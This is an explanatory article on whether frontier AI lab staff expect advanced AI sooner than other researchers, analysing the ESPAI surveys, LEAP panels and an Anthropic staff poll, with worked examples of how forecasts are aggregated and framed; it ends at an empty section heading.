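# Do frontier AI lab staff expect advanced AI sooner than other AI researchers? The survey evidence

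## The groups being compared and what a timeline is

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability, most often the ability to do nearly all the work that people do. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. A common claim is that their staff, many of whom work in San Francisco, expect human-level AI much sooner than AI researchers elsewhere do.

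Two forecasts about twenty years apart seem to show clearly that frontier lab staff expect advanced AI sooner than other researchers do. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* opens with that remark. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The respondents' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047.

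It is hard to say how much of that gap reflects disagreement, because it comes from comparing one executive's remark with 1,714 answers to a questionnaire, and the two concern different milestones. Measuring the gap properly requires first knowing who is in each group and exactly what each group forecast.

### Six groups, some of them overlapping

Lab leaders, such as Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman, give their dates in speeches, essays and interviews. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours reviewed several groups of forecasters. It says that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of models, but that they tend to be optimists about AI and gain from hype. Both points seem right. However much weight their forecasts deserve, a leader's date is weak evidence of what the lab's staff think.

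The claim is about lab staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic, which published the study, with US adults. Its headline figures are for staff as a whole, so they don't show the views of the company's researchers alone.

Published researchers are people with recent papers at major machine-learning conferences, wherever they work. For the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), Grace and colleagues collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six venues, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and wrote to them all. The procedure did not exclude lab staff, and the respondents who agreed to be thanked by name include Neel Nanda and Iason Gabriel, both of Google DeepMind. Grace and colleagues split some results into academia and industry, but "industry" covers all companies, most of which are not frontier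 labs.

The overlap shrinks any measured gap a little. If a tenth of a survey's respondents were lab staff with typical lab views, the average probability across all respondents would differ from the lab average by nine tenths of the true difference between lab staff and everyone else.

Another group is the mixed expert panel, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025 included 97 researchers from policy think tanks, 60 economists, 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry. More than half of them work in economics or policy, so a headline about what "AI experts" believe may rest largely on people who study the effects of AI and do not build it.

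LEAP also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), people can qualify through a very accurate record on Good Judgment Open, an online tournament about geopolitics. Superforecasters have stayed accurate on such questions over several years, but 80,000 Hours points out that this accuracy may not carry over to a technology that does not exist yet. The last group is the public, represented by 1,022 people in that wave of LEAP and by the US adults whom Sacher and colleagues compared with Anthropic's staff.

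### A timeline is a set of probabilities

A single year is a poor summary of what anyone believes about the arrival of a technology. Take an invented researcher, Ana, who in 2026 thinks about one milestone and settles on these odds:

| Chance that the milestone has arrived | Year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2030 |
| 50% | 2041 |
| 90% | 2080 |

These are her 10%, 50% and 90% years. The 50% year, 2041, is her median year, which means Ana thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive by the end of 2041 as after it. She is not predicting that it will arrive in that particular year. She gives a 40% chance to it arriving between 2030 and 2041, another 40% to the much longer period between 2041 and 2080, and the last 10% to it arriving later or never. This lopsided spread is natural because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could arrive far in the future.

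Now suppose Ana tells a journalist that the milestone could be here by 2030, and a colleague with the same odds says it will probably take until the 2040s. Both are being honest, but a reader who compares the quotations will find a gap of ten years or more between two identical forecasts.

The opening contrast may be an example of this. The published researchers who gave 2047 as their median year also gave a 10% chance of reaching the same milestone by 2027. Amodei's date falls at the early end of their range. Any disagreement between him and them is about how likely 2027 was, and he gave no probability in his remark.

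A group's timeline needs one more step, because someone has to combine the individual answers. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent and fitted a smooth curve through them (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100%). They then averaged the curves. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on up to Fₙ(t) are the probabilities that n respondents give to arrival by year t, the group's curve is

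F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the group's median year is the t at which F(t) reaches 50%. The definition of an "aggregate forecast" in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the same procedure. The result need not match the median year of the middle respondent, which is the sort of figure that the Forecasting Research Institute usually reports for LEAP. Two reports can both say "median" and mean different calculations.

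### The milestones, and two ways of asking about them

The 2047 figure is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition comes from a 2016 survey described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. They also told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could arrive before anyone has lost a job to it.

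Full automation of labor (FAOL), a milestone from the same surveys, is defined by occupations instead of tasks. It is reached when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the combined forecast for FAOL was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for HLMI, even though the two milestones sound almost identical.

Other surveys use nearly the same name for something else. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports forecasts of "high- or human-level machine intelligence" from a survey in late 2019. There, the term means machines that can do "every or almost every task" that humans can do.

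Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning, so a forecast of when it will arrive is of little use without a definition. 80,000 Hours describes the definition that company leaders use as "unclear". LEAP defines AGI precisely, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, has a four-part definition that includes robotics, so a system that could do every desk job but no physical tasks would count as AGI for LEAP but not for Metaculus. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition too strict because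 robotics lags behind the rest of the field, and too loose because it doesn't test for long projects or new scientific insight.

Survey designers also choose between two types of question. In a fixed-probability question, they give a probability and ask for a year, such as the year when there will be a 50% chance of HLMI. In a fixed-year question, they give a year and ask for a probability, such as the chance of HLMI within 20 years. Ana would use the same curve to answer both. She would say 2030 if asked when the chance reaches 10%, and 10% if asked how likely the milestone is by 2030.

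Unlike Ana's, real respondents' answers depend on which form of the question they get. Grace and colleagues gave each form to a random half of their sample. The fixed-probability half put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the fixed-year half's answers implied 34 years. That 17-year difference is almost as large as the one between Amodei and the researchers. The 2047 figure combines both halves with equal weight.

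### Raw gaps and same-question gaps

The twenty-year difference in the opening contrast is a raw gap, meaning the difference between two groups' published figures with no adjustment for how each was obtained. A same-question gap is the difference between two groups that answered the same question at about the same time. For example, Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A difference in wording cannot explain that gap of 52 percentage points, but US adults are not AI researchers, so this gap does not test the claim either. A direct test would need lab staff and published researchers to answer the same question at about the same time.

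Even if a survey found that lab staff expect advanced AI sooner, the reason could be unclear. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) gave the same questionnaire to people attending three AI conferences in 2018, the large general conferences ICML and IJCAI and a smaller-scope one on human-level AI. Attendees of the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates on every forecast, with less uncertainty. Perhaps people go to such a conference because they already think human-level AI is near, or perhaps they know more about it than the others do. Either explanation could also apply to lab staff, who chose their employers.

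Before believing a figure for either kind of gap, a reader has four things to check. The opening contrast fails on all of them.

| Check | Amodei | Published researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Same milestone? | Better than almost all humans at almost all things | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Same date? | January 2025 | October 2023 |
| Same kind of answer? | Two years named in a remark, with no probability | The year in which an averaged curve reaches 50% |
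| Comparable samples? | One chief executive | 1,714 researchers, in a survey with a 15% response rate |

The word "almost" in the first row may make a real difference to a forecast. The median forecasts that Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected gave a 50% chance of automating 90% of human tasks in 25 years, and of automating 99% of them in 50.

The date of a forecast matters because opinion has moved fast. The published researchers' median year for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, in the roughly fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A gap between a 2023 figure and a 2025 figure could therefore be due partly, or even mostly, to the passage of time. Leaders' forecasts shift as well. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI more capable than everyone may be "only 1–2 years" away, which by then meant 2027 or 2028.

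Different kinds of timeline answers are easy to confuse. At Davos, Amodei also said that he did not know if it would be 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer, according to Windows Central. Recording his answer as "2027" leaves out those hedges. LEAP's median year is conditional. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Together, those answers imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050. The unconditional median, which is the year to compare with 2047, would fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

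Gizmodo made a similar mistake when it reported that LEAP's experts gave a scenario of rapid AI progress only a 23% chance. The experts had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario, not that it had a 23% chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute has since corrected the wording of its own report.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias among the main limits of expert surveys, along with framing effects and anchoring, in which a number respondents have already seen influences their answers. Selection bias can arise from the choice of whom to invite, and again when most of those invited do not reply. It can also arise from differences in occupation. Anthropic's staff presumably include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, while everyone on the ESPAI list has written a research paper, so a comparison between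 the two would mix the effect of working at a lab with the effect of doing research. A fairer comparison would be between people who do the same kind of research at different institutions.

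## Finding what published researchers expect

Most claims about what "AI researchers" expect are based on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the survey four times since 2016, and three sets of results are public. The median forecast year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between the first two rounds, then moved 13 years earlier in the third.

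| Round | Authors invited | Number invited | Response rate | People who answered | Median year for HLMI | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | 1,634 | 21% | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML (a random share) | about 4,270 | 17% | 738 | 2060 | 37 |
| 2023 | Those two, plus ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR | 20,066 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most selective machine-learning conferences. The 2023 survey added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and one journal, JMLR. The organizers took every name from these venues' lists of recent authors, so they didn't have to decide who counts as an expert. They tried to write to all of those authors in 2016 and 2023, but only to a random share in 2022, because the rest went to another team's survey. Adding the four venues probably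 didn't change the 2023 forecast, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held much the same opinions as authors from the original two.

Two figures in the table differ slightly from some other accounts. Some early write-ups of the 2022 survey give 2059 instead of 2060, presumably because of rounding. The 15% response rate for 2023 excludes 1,607 addresses that bounced; the 2,778 responses are 14% of all 20,066 invitations.

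The newest published ESPAI figures date from October 2023. There was also a 2024 round, whose results Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, described as "coming soon" in October 2025. AI Impacts had posted none of them on its blog by January 2026, and none seem to have come out since.

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* didn't publish the 2023 survey results until October 2025, so a citation to the journal version makes the opinions look two years more recent than they are.

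### How AI Impacts runs the survey

The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The organizers first ran a pilot with two random groups of 1,003 authors to decide whether to pay people, offering money to only one group. After comparing the response rates, they offered everyone $50. They also sent an advance notice and many reminders.

The survey team tested new questions on computer science graduate students and others, who explained what they thought each question meant. Most of the questions, however, came from earlier surveys. The definition of HLMI and the way of asking about it have stayed almost the same since 2016, so a change in the median is unlikely to come from a change in wording.

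To keep the 2023 survey short, the organizers randomly sent some people to the HLMI question and others to one about full automation of labor, which drew much later dates. That is why only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents gave a forecast for HLMI. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, according to Grace. The 1,714 are therefore close to a random sample of everyone who took the survey, though not necessarily of everyone who was invited.

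Respondents who got the fixed-probability question gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Those who got the fixed-year question gave the chance of HLMI existing within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent therefore supplied three points, each pairing a time with a probability.

### From three answers to one median year

Three points are not yet a timeline, because they leave out all the years in between. The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's answers fills these in. Two numbers fix its exact form: a shape k, which governs how it bends, and a scale θ, which stretches it over more or fewer years. The probability of arrival within t years is

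F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. If a respondent's three points are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), the fitting procedure looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²

Grace and colleagues then averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average crosses 50%.

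An example with two invented researchers shows what the averaging does. Ben thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within a year and a half, a 50% chance within 10 years and a 90% chance within 33. Chloe expects everything to take five times as long, so her answers are 7½, 50 and 165 years. A gamma curve with k = 1 fits both of them almost perfectly, and with that shape the formula shrinks to something a pocket calculator can handle:

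Ben: F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10)

Chloe: F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/50)

| Years from now | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| 20 | 75% | 24% | 50% |
| 30 | 88% | 34% | 61% |
| 50 | 97% | 50% | 73% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 20 years. Ben's own median is 10 years and Chloe's is 50, so taking the median of their medians gives a group timeline of 30 years instead. The averaged curve reaches 50% sooner here because Ben's probability climbs quickly, and by year 20 he is as far above 50% as Chloe is below it. With other curves, the averaged figure can be later than the median of the individual medians.

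If a lab surveyed its employees and reported the middle employee's median year, part of the difference between that figure and the ESPAI median would come from calculating the two differently. In the example, two groups with identical beliefs would seem to be ten years apart.

The effect is smaller in the real data, at least for HLMI. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers in detail. Among people who got the fixed-probability form, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, while the median answer to the 50% question was 20 years. A three-year difference would explain only a small part of a twenty-year gap.

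Averaging the years directly gives absurd results. The mean answer was 1,310 years for the 50% question and about 457,000 years for the 90% question. A few people entered enormous numbers, and low answers can't offset them because an answer can be as large as anyone likes but can't go below zero.

Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, but the average barely reflects how sure the doubters are. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the average only drops to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds responds more to such differences, giving about 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. But it fails on the ESPAI data, because in almost any year some respondents' curves are so close to 0% or 100% that they would pull the whole group's figure there too.

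Adamczewski uses the median respondent's probability in each year instead of the average, but reports very low confidence that this is an improvement. For HLMI, the median curve is below the averaged curve in the early years and above it later. The choice of method can therefore affect a comparison of two groups' 10% years, as it can a comparison of their median years.

The gamma curve has also drawn criticism. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of a person's points but usually not all three, and the fitted curve sometimes misses the third by a lot. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Even so, when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through every point, the group's forecast hardly changed. When checking a published timeline, it is therefore more useful to look at how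 the answers were combined than at which curve was fitted to them.

### The disagreement behind the median

The combined 2023 forecast gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2047, and an 80% chance by 2110. The median is 16 years after the 20% date but 63 years before the 80% date.

Part of that range comes from each respondent's own uncertainty, and part comes from disagreement between respondents. The raw answers help separate the two. The table shows the median answer to each question that Adamczewski tabulated for HLMI, along with the 15th and 85th percentiles.

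| Question about HLMI, October 2023 | 15th percentile | Middle answer | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The second row is the most relevant to the claim about lab staff. At least 15% of the researchers who got this question answered seven years or less, which put their median year at 2030 or earlier. In the other half of the sample, at least 15% gave HLMI a 50% chance or better by 2033. So roughly one published researcher in seven already held what people now call a "lab" timeline in 2023, though some of them may have worked at labs. A remark from one lab employee who expects HLMI by 2030 is therefore poor evidence that lab staff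 expect it sooner than other researchers.

At the other end, another 15% gave 50 years or more, which means a median year of 2073 or later. With a spread this wide, two groups could have medians ten years apart even if most people in both held views that would not be unusual in either.

A bigger sample does not reduce this kind of disagreement. Grace and colleagues had almost four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, so they could estimate the average opinion more precisely and draw a narrower band of statistical error around their curve. They warn readers not to take the narrower band for a growing consensus, since opinions had not converged. Grace adds that when forecasts differ this much, most individual forecasts must be far off, though the group's combined forecast could still be good.

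Because of the spread, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve rather than a median year alone. The reanalysis has its own median, 2073, which people have begun to cite as a competing estimate to 2047. Both medians come from the same respondents in the same month. They differ mostly because Adamczewski's curve also counts the answers about full automation of labor.

The 2023 survey contains one independent check on the HLMI forecast. Grace and colleagues asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, not far from the 24 years in the combined forecast. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but a projection for one area is weak evidence of when machines will be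 able to do every task. It also assumes a steady pace, whereas 60% of the respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

### How quickly the median moves

For years, published researchers' forecasts appeared stable. The median year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. In September and October 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress*. The researchers' combined forecast was also 2060, though for the slightly easier milestone of machines that can do every or almost every human task.

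Researchers' median date for human-level AI stayed roughly the same between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37. If they had still expected a 45-year wait in 2022, the median date would have been 2067.

Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. The combined median of this small panel moved from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 three years later. The panel was too small for the shift to be statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that anyone became more skeptical. Resurveying the same people is still the best available way to find out whether they change their minds. ESPAI takes a new sample each time, and the field has been growing fast. The number of NeurIPS and ICML authors whom the organizers contacted rose from 1,634 in 2016 to about 4,270 in 2022, even though the later figure leaves out those assigned to the other survey.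 The ESPAI median could therefore move because researchers have revised their forecasts or because newcomers with different forecasts have joined the field.

The median then dropped from 2060 to 2047 between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Sampling luck is unlikely to explain the drop. Grace and colleagues tested the change among people given the fixed-probability form and found that a difference that large would occur by chance about once in ten thousand tries if opinion had not moved. Even people given the fixed-year form, which reliably produces later dates, put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away in 2023, sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

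A reasonable guess is that the results changed because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys. The only evidence for this is the timing, and much else happened in AI that year.

Forecasts of narrower achievements moved far less. In both rounds the organizers asked about the same 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. The median year for a task moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Some of this contrast is unavoidable, since a task expected within a decade cannot move 13 years earlier. Even so, it is odd that HLMI moved so much earlier while a third of the tasks leading up to it moved later. Researchers may know a good deal about the next few years of their field but be close to guessing about HLMI, so that a striking product launch can shift their guess by a decade. Or they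 may have revised their view of what would follow once the specific tasks were done. Either way, the HLMI median can go out of date quickly.

Researchers' expectations have had time to change since the October 2023 survey. Respondents had known GPT-4 for seven months when they answered. It is now December 2026, and more than two and a half times as long has passed since that survey as passed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" was a fair summary when the results came out, but it should now be in the past tense and include the survey date.

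These surveys don't show where the median stands now. If rapid progress in AI moved it earlier once, the progress since 2023 has probably moved it earlier again, though that is an inference from a single shift. The common comparison between a lab employee's 2026 forecast and the 2047 figure therefore probably exaggerates the gap.

### Newer surveys that give no date

With no recent ESPAI figure available, people have used other surveys of researchers to show that the field doubts the labs' timelines. They most often cite one by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the scientific society that runs the AAAI conference. In a 2025 report on that survey, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

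That is an opinion about a method, and a timeline needs a date. Imagine a researcher who gives current methods a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2035 when scaled up, and who thinks that if they fail, there is a 40% chance that some new idea will succeed by then. This person belongs with the 76%. Yet the total chance of AGI by 2035 is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.52

which makes for a median year before 2035. The reverse is possible too. Someone might believe that scaling will work in the end and expect shortages of chips and electricity to hold it up until the 2060s.

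The AAAI result has some bearing on the dispute. People who doubt that scaling is enough have a reason to doubt forecasts of AGI within two or three years, because those forecasts leave little time for new ideas to arrive and mature. How much they doubt them depends on how soon they expect those ideas, which the 76% figure doesn't measure. Respondents may also have had different systems in mind when they read "AGI".

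A survey that Tech Brew (2025) covered has the same problem. In it, 51% of AI researchers called AGI inevitable, but they did not have to say when they expected it. Someone who expects AGI in 2130 could give the same answer as someone who expects it in 2030.

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The article appeared on November 7, 2026, three years after the last published ESPAI answers, but this result doesn't show how timelines have changed since then, because a wish to slow down is compatible with almost any forecast. One researcher may want a pause because dangerous systems seem two years away, and another because today's systems already do harm, even if the promised ones are a distant prospect.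 Comparing the survey's respondents with lab staff would require the original questionnaire, a description of the sample and the answers to any question about dates.

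## Finding what lab staff and lab leaders expect

There is far less evidence about lab staff than about published researchers. Almost everything outsiders know about what ordinary employees expect comes from one poll at one company, and most statements about what "the labs" think are based on remarks by a few executives.

The poll is half of the study in which Sacher and colleagues compared Anthropic's employees with US adults. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026) describes it in detail in Korean. Two of the study's five authors are academic economists, Charles Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, and Korinek also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. The team wanted to know why predictions of AI's economic effects range from almost nothing to explosive growth. They were not comparing lab staff with other AI researchers, so they had no reason to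 survey those researchers too.

### How the Anthropic poll worked

Anthropic polled its staff over four days in August 2026. The polling company Morning Consult asked US adults most of the same questions that month.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | August 9–12, 2026 | August 11–23, 2026 |
| Number of people | 1,334 | 10,980 |
| Source of the sample | All departments of the company | An online panel that people volunteer to join |
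| Weighting | None | Age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, region and household income |
| Year in questions about the future | 2030 | 2027 for half the sample, 2030 for the other half |
| "Don't know" option | No, but staff could skip a question | Yes |

Sacher and colleagues started with 16,395 completed questionnaires from the public and removed repeat respondents, which left 10,980 people. They then gave more weight to answers from groups that were underrepresented in the sample, so that the results would resemble the whole country. But weighting can't correct for every difference between the panel and the public. People without internet access can't join, and someone who volunteers for online surveys may be keener on technology than a neighbor of the same age, income and education. If so, the public's figures are a little too high, and the true gap between the public and Anthropic's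 staff is wider than the published one.

The staff figures are unweighted, so a department where most people replied counts for more than one of the same size where few did. That would matter if, say, engineers and recruiters had very different expectations. Separately, staff who didn't reply may have different expectations from those who did. Sacher and colleagues also stress that the answers are employees' opinions, not Anthropic's plans or official forecasts.

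The "don't know" option makes a small difference too. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose it, depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those people out of the percentages. A reported figure of 39% therefore means 39% of the adults who gave an opinion, or between 31% and 34% of everyone who saw the question. An unsure employee had to guess or skip the question. None of this can explain a gap of 50 points, but a gap between lab staff and other researchers could be much smaller, and a difference of five or eight points might then change the conclusion.

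### What the staff expect by 2030

The questions about AI's abilities covered eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional. They judged only technical ability, not whether any company would choose to use AI for the task.

Staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can do now but disagreed about the years ahead. The next table adds some figures from IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Business Insider's coverage of the study.

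| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | Over half | 5% |
| Say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| US unemployment rate that most expect in 2030 | Above 12% | About 8% or lower |
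| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The 91% in the first row is the share of surveyed Anthropic staff who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. It does not show how confident any of them were. Suppose every employee thought there was a 55% chance and every member of the public thought there was a 45% chance. If people say they "expect" whatever they consider more likely than not, then 100% of the staff and none of the public would expect the discovery, though their probabilities would be only ten percentage points apart. Their probabilities could also be much further apart.

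For the same reason, the 91% can't be turned into a median year. The median employee expects AI to have this ability by 2030, and the median adult expects it after 2030 or never, but their answers could be two years apart or fifty. To measure the gap, Sacher and colleagues would have had to publish the years people gave, or ask for probabilities as the ESPAI organizers do.

Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults between September 17 and 24, about a month after the first survey, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. No other result changed as much. Chance alone would rarely produce a five-point rise in samples this large, though the makeup of a volunteer panel can also change in ways that weighting doesn't correct. No one polled the staff again, so it is unknown whether their answers changed too. Comparisons between the August staff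 figure and later surveys of other groups need to allow for some change of this kind.

### Why "your own work" is a different question for each group

Staff and the public answered the same question about their own work, and their answers differed by 47 points. That gap doesn't necessarily mean they expect different things from AI, because the question is about a different job for each person. An electrician and a software engineer could agree completely about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give very different answers.

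An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose everyone in the country, including everyone at Anthropic, agrees that by 2030 AI could do 80% of desk work and 20% of all other work. A company with only desk workers would give an average answer of 80%. If 40% of the country's workers had desk jobs, the national average would be

0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 20% = 44%

and a gap of 36 points would appear between people who agree about everything.

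The real answers vary by occupation. According to IT之家, workers in skilled trades, production and transport thought AI could take over the smallest share of their work, while people in technology, business and finance gave larger shares, as Anthropic's staff did. Some of the 47 points must therefore come from differences in people's jobs. Comparing Anthropic's engineers with engineers at other companies would remove most of that effect. The question about a Nobel-level discovery avoids the problem because the task is the same for every respondent.

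The staff's median answer was that by the end of 2030, AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model. This may be their most relevant forecast, because it comes closest to measuring whether they expect future models to build their own successors. Sacher and colleagues mention this possibility, which could make progress much faster.

The last 5% of that work could still limit how fast development goes. A project that takes 20 months today would take one month if AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their present speed. Development could not get more than 20 times faster until AI took over some of the remaining work. An employee who answers 95% and one who answers 100% may therefore have very different futures in mind.

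This question would be worth asking published researchers. Many of them train models, so they know what the work involves, and their answers would depend much less on their jobs than answers about "your own work" would.

### The growth figures and the reasons for the gap

The 17.1% economic growth figure is a model's calculation from staff answers, not a forecast that staff gave. Sacher and colleagues took each person's answers on five subjects (what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs) and put them into an economic model that Anthropic had released in September. The model calculated a 2030 growth rate from each person's answers. The calculations covered 1,093 of the staff and 3,259 of the adults.

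An economy that grows by 17.1% a year doubles in about four and a half years. At 5.4% it takes about thirteen years, and the US economy grew by 2.2% last year. The 17.1% figure depends on the model as much as on the answers from Anthropic staff, so it may not be what they expect. An employee could give all the answers that lead the model to 17.1% and still think growth that fast is impossible, perhaps because electricity shortages or slow regulators would prevent it.

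The growth gap is also a poor measure of timelines. Sacher and colleagues broke it down by cause and found that the largest was disagreement about how much time AI saves. Two people who expect AI to have the same abilities in the same year can forecast very different growth rates because they disagree about how useful those abilities will be in everyday work.

Staff and the public agree on what AI can do today, yet 59% of staff say that it cuts the time a task takes by at least three quarters, compared with 26% of the adults who use it at work. The gap is probably due partly to how staff use AI. IT之家 points out that they have larger budgets for AI tools and often get to try models before their release. Members of the public may know that AI can write software without having seen how much time it can save. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) describes a separate Anthropic report on the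 company's own workforce. By August 2026, the month of the poll, AI agents at the company were logging six times as many working hours as the employees, and Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's repository.

Sacher and colleagues conclude that lab staff and the public probably share a theory of how the labor market works but differ in their experience of AI. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong.

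That is a sensible reading of the unemployment answers, but it doesn't show whether working at Anthropic made the staff expect faster progress or they already expected it before they applied. A better test would be to ask new employees for their forecasts in their first week and again a year later. If their predicted dates moved earlier by more than those of similar people outside the company, working at a lab would be the likely cause.

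Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, who co-wrote the study, gave another reason to take the staff seriously. He said the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI, so what happens inside it may show what will happen elsewhere. This may well be true of how people work, but it is less clear that it applies to forecasts, since people can adopt a technology early and still be wrong about how quickly it will improve.

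### The comparison that is still missing

We can't infer what published researchers would have said from what the public thinks. The study's findings are compatible with 85% of those researchers expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which would make the gap between lab and field six points, or with only 45% expecting one, which would make it 46 points.

Published researchers' expectations don't necessarily fall between those of lab staff and the public. Researchers know more about AI than most people and don't usually work at a frontier lab, but knowing more can make a person more or less skeptical. A researcher who has spent ten years on robot hands or machine reasoning may know of more unsolved problems than someone who has only used a chatbot.

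Sacher and colleagues also had answers from a third group. Anthropic put a shortened version of the questions on its website on September 9, and 23,075 people from 146 countries completed it within 48 hours. Some of them were presumably AI researchers, but their answers would not represent the field, because the respondents were visitors to an AI company's website who chose to answer questions about the future of the economy.

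A lab could supply half of the missing comparison by asking its staff the ESPAI question about HLMI, word for word and in both forms, and recording which of them do research. This would not take long, since Anthropic got answers from 1,334 people in four days. Someone would also have to ask published researchers the same question again.

### Other staff polls

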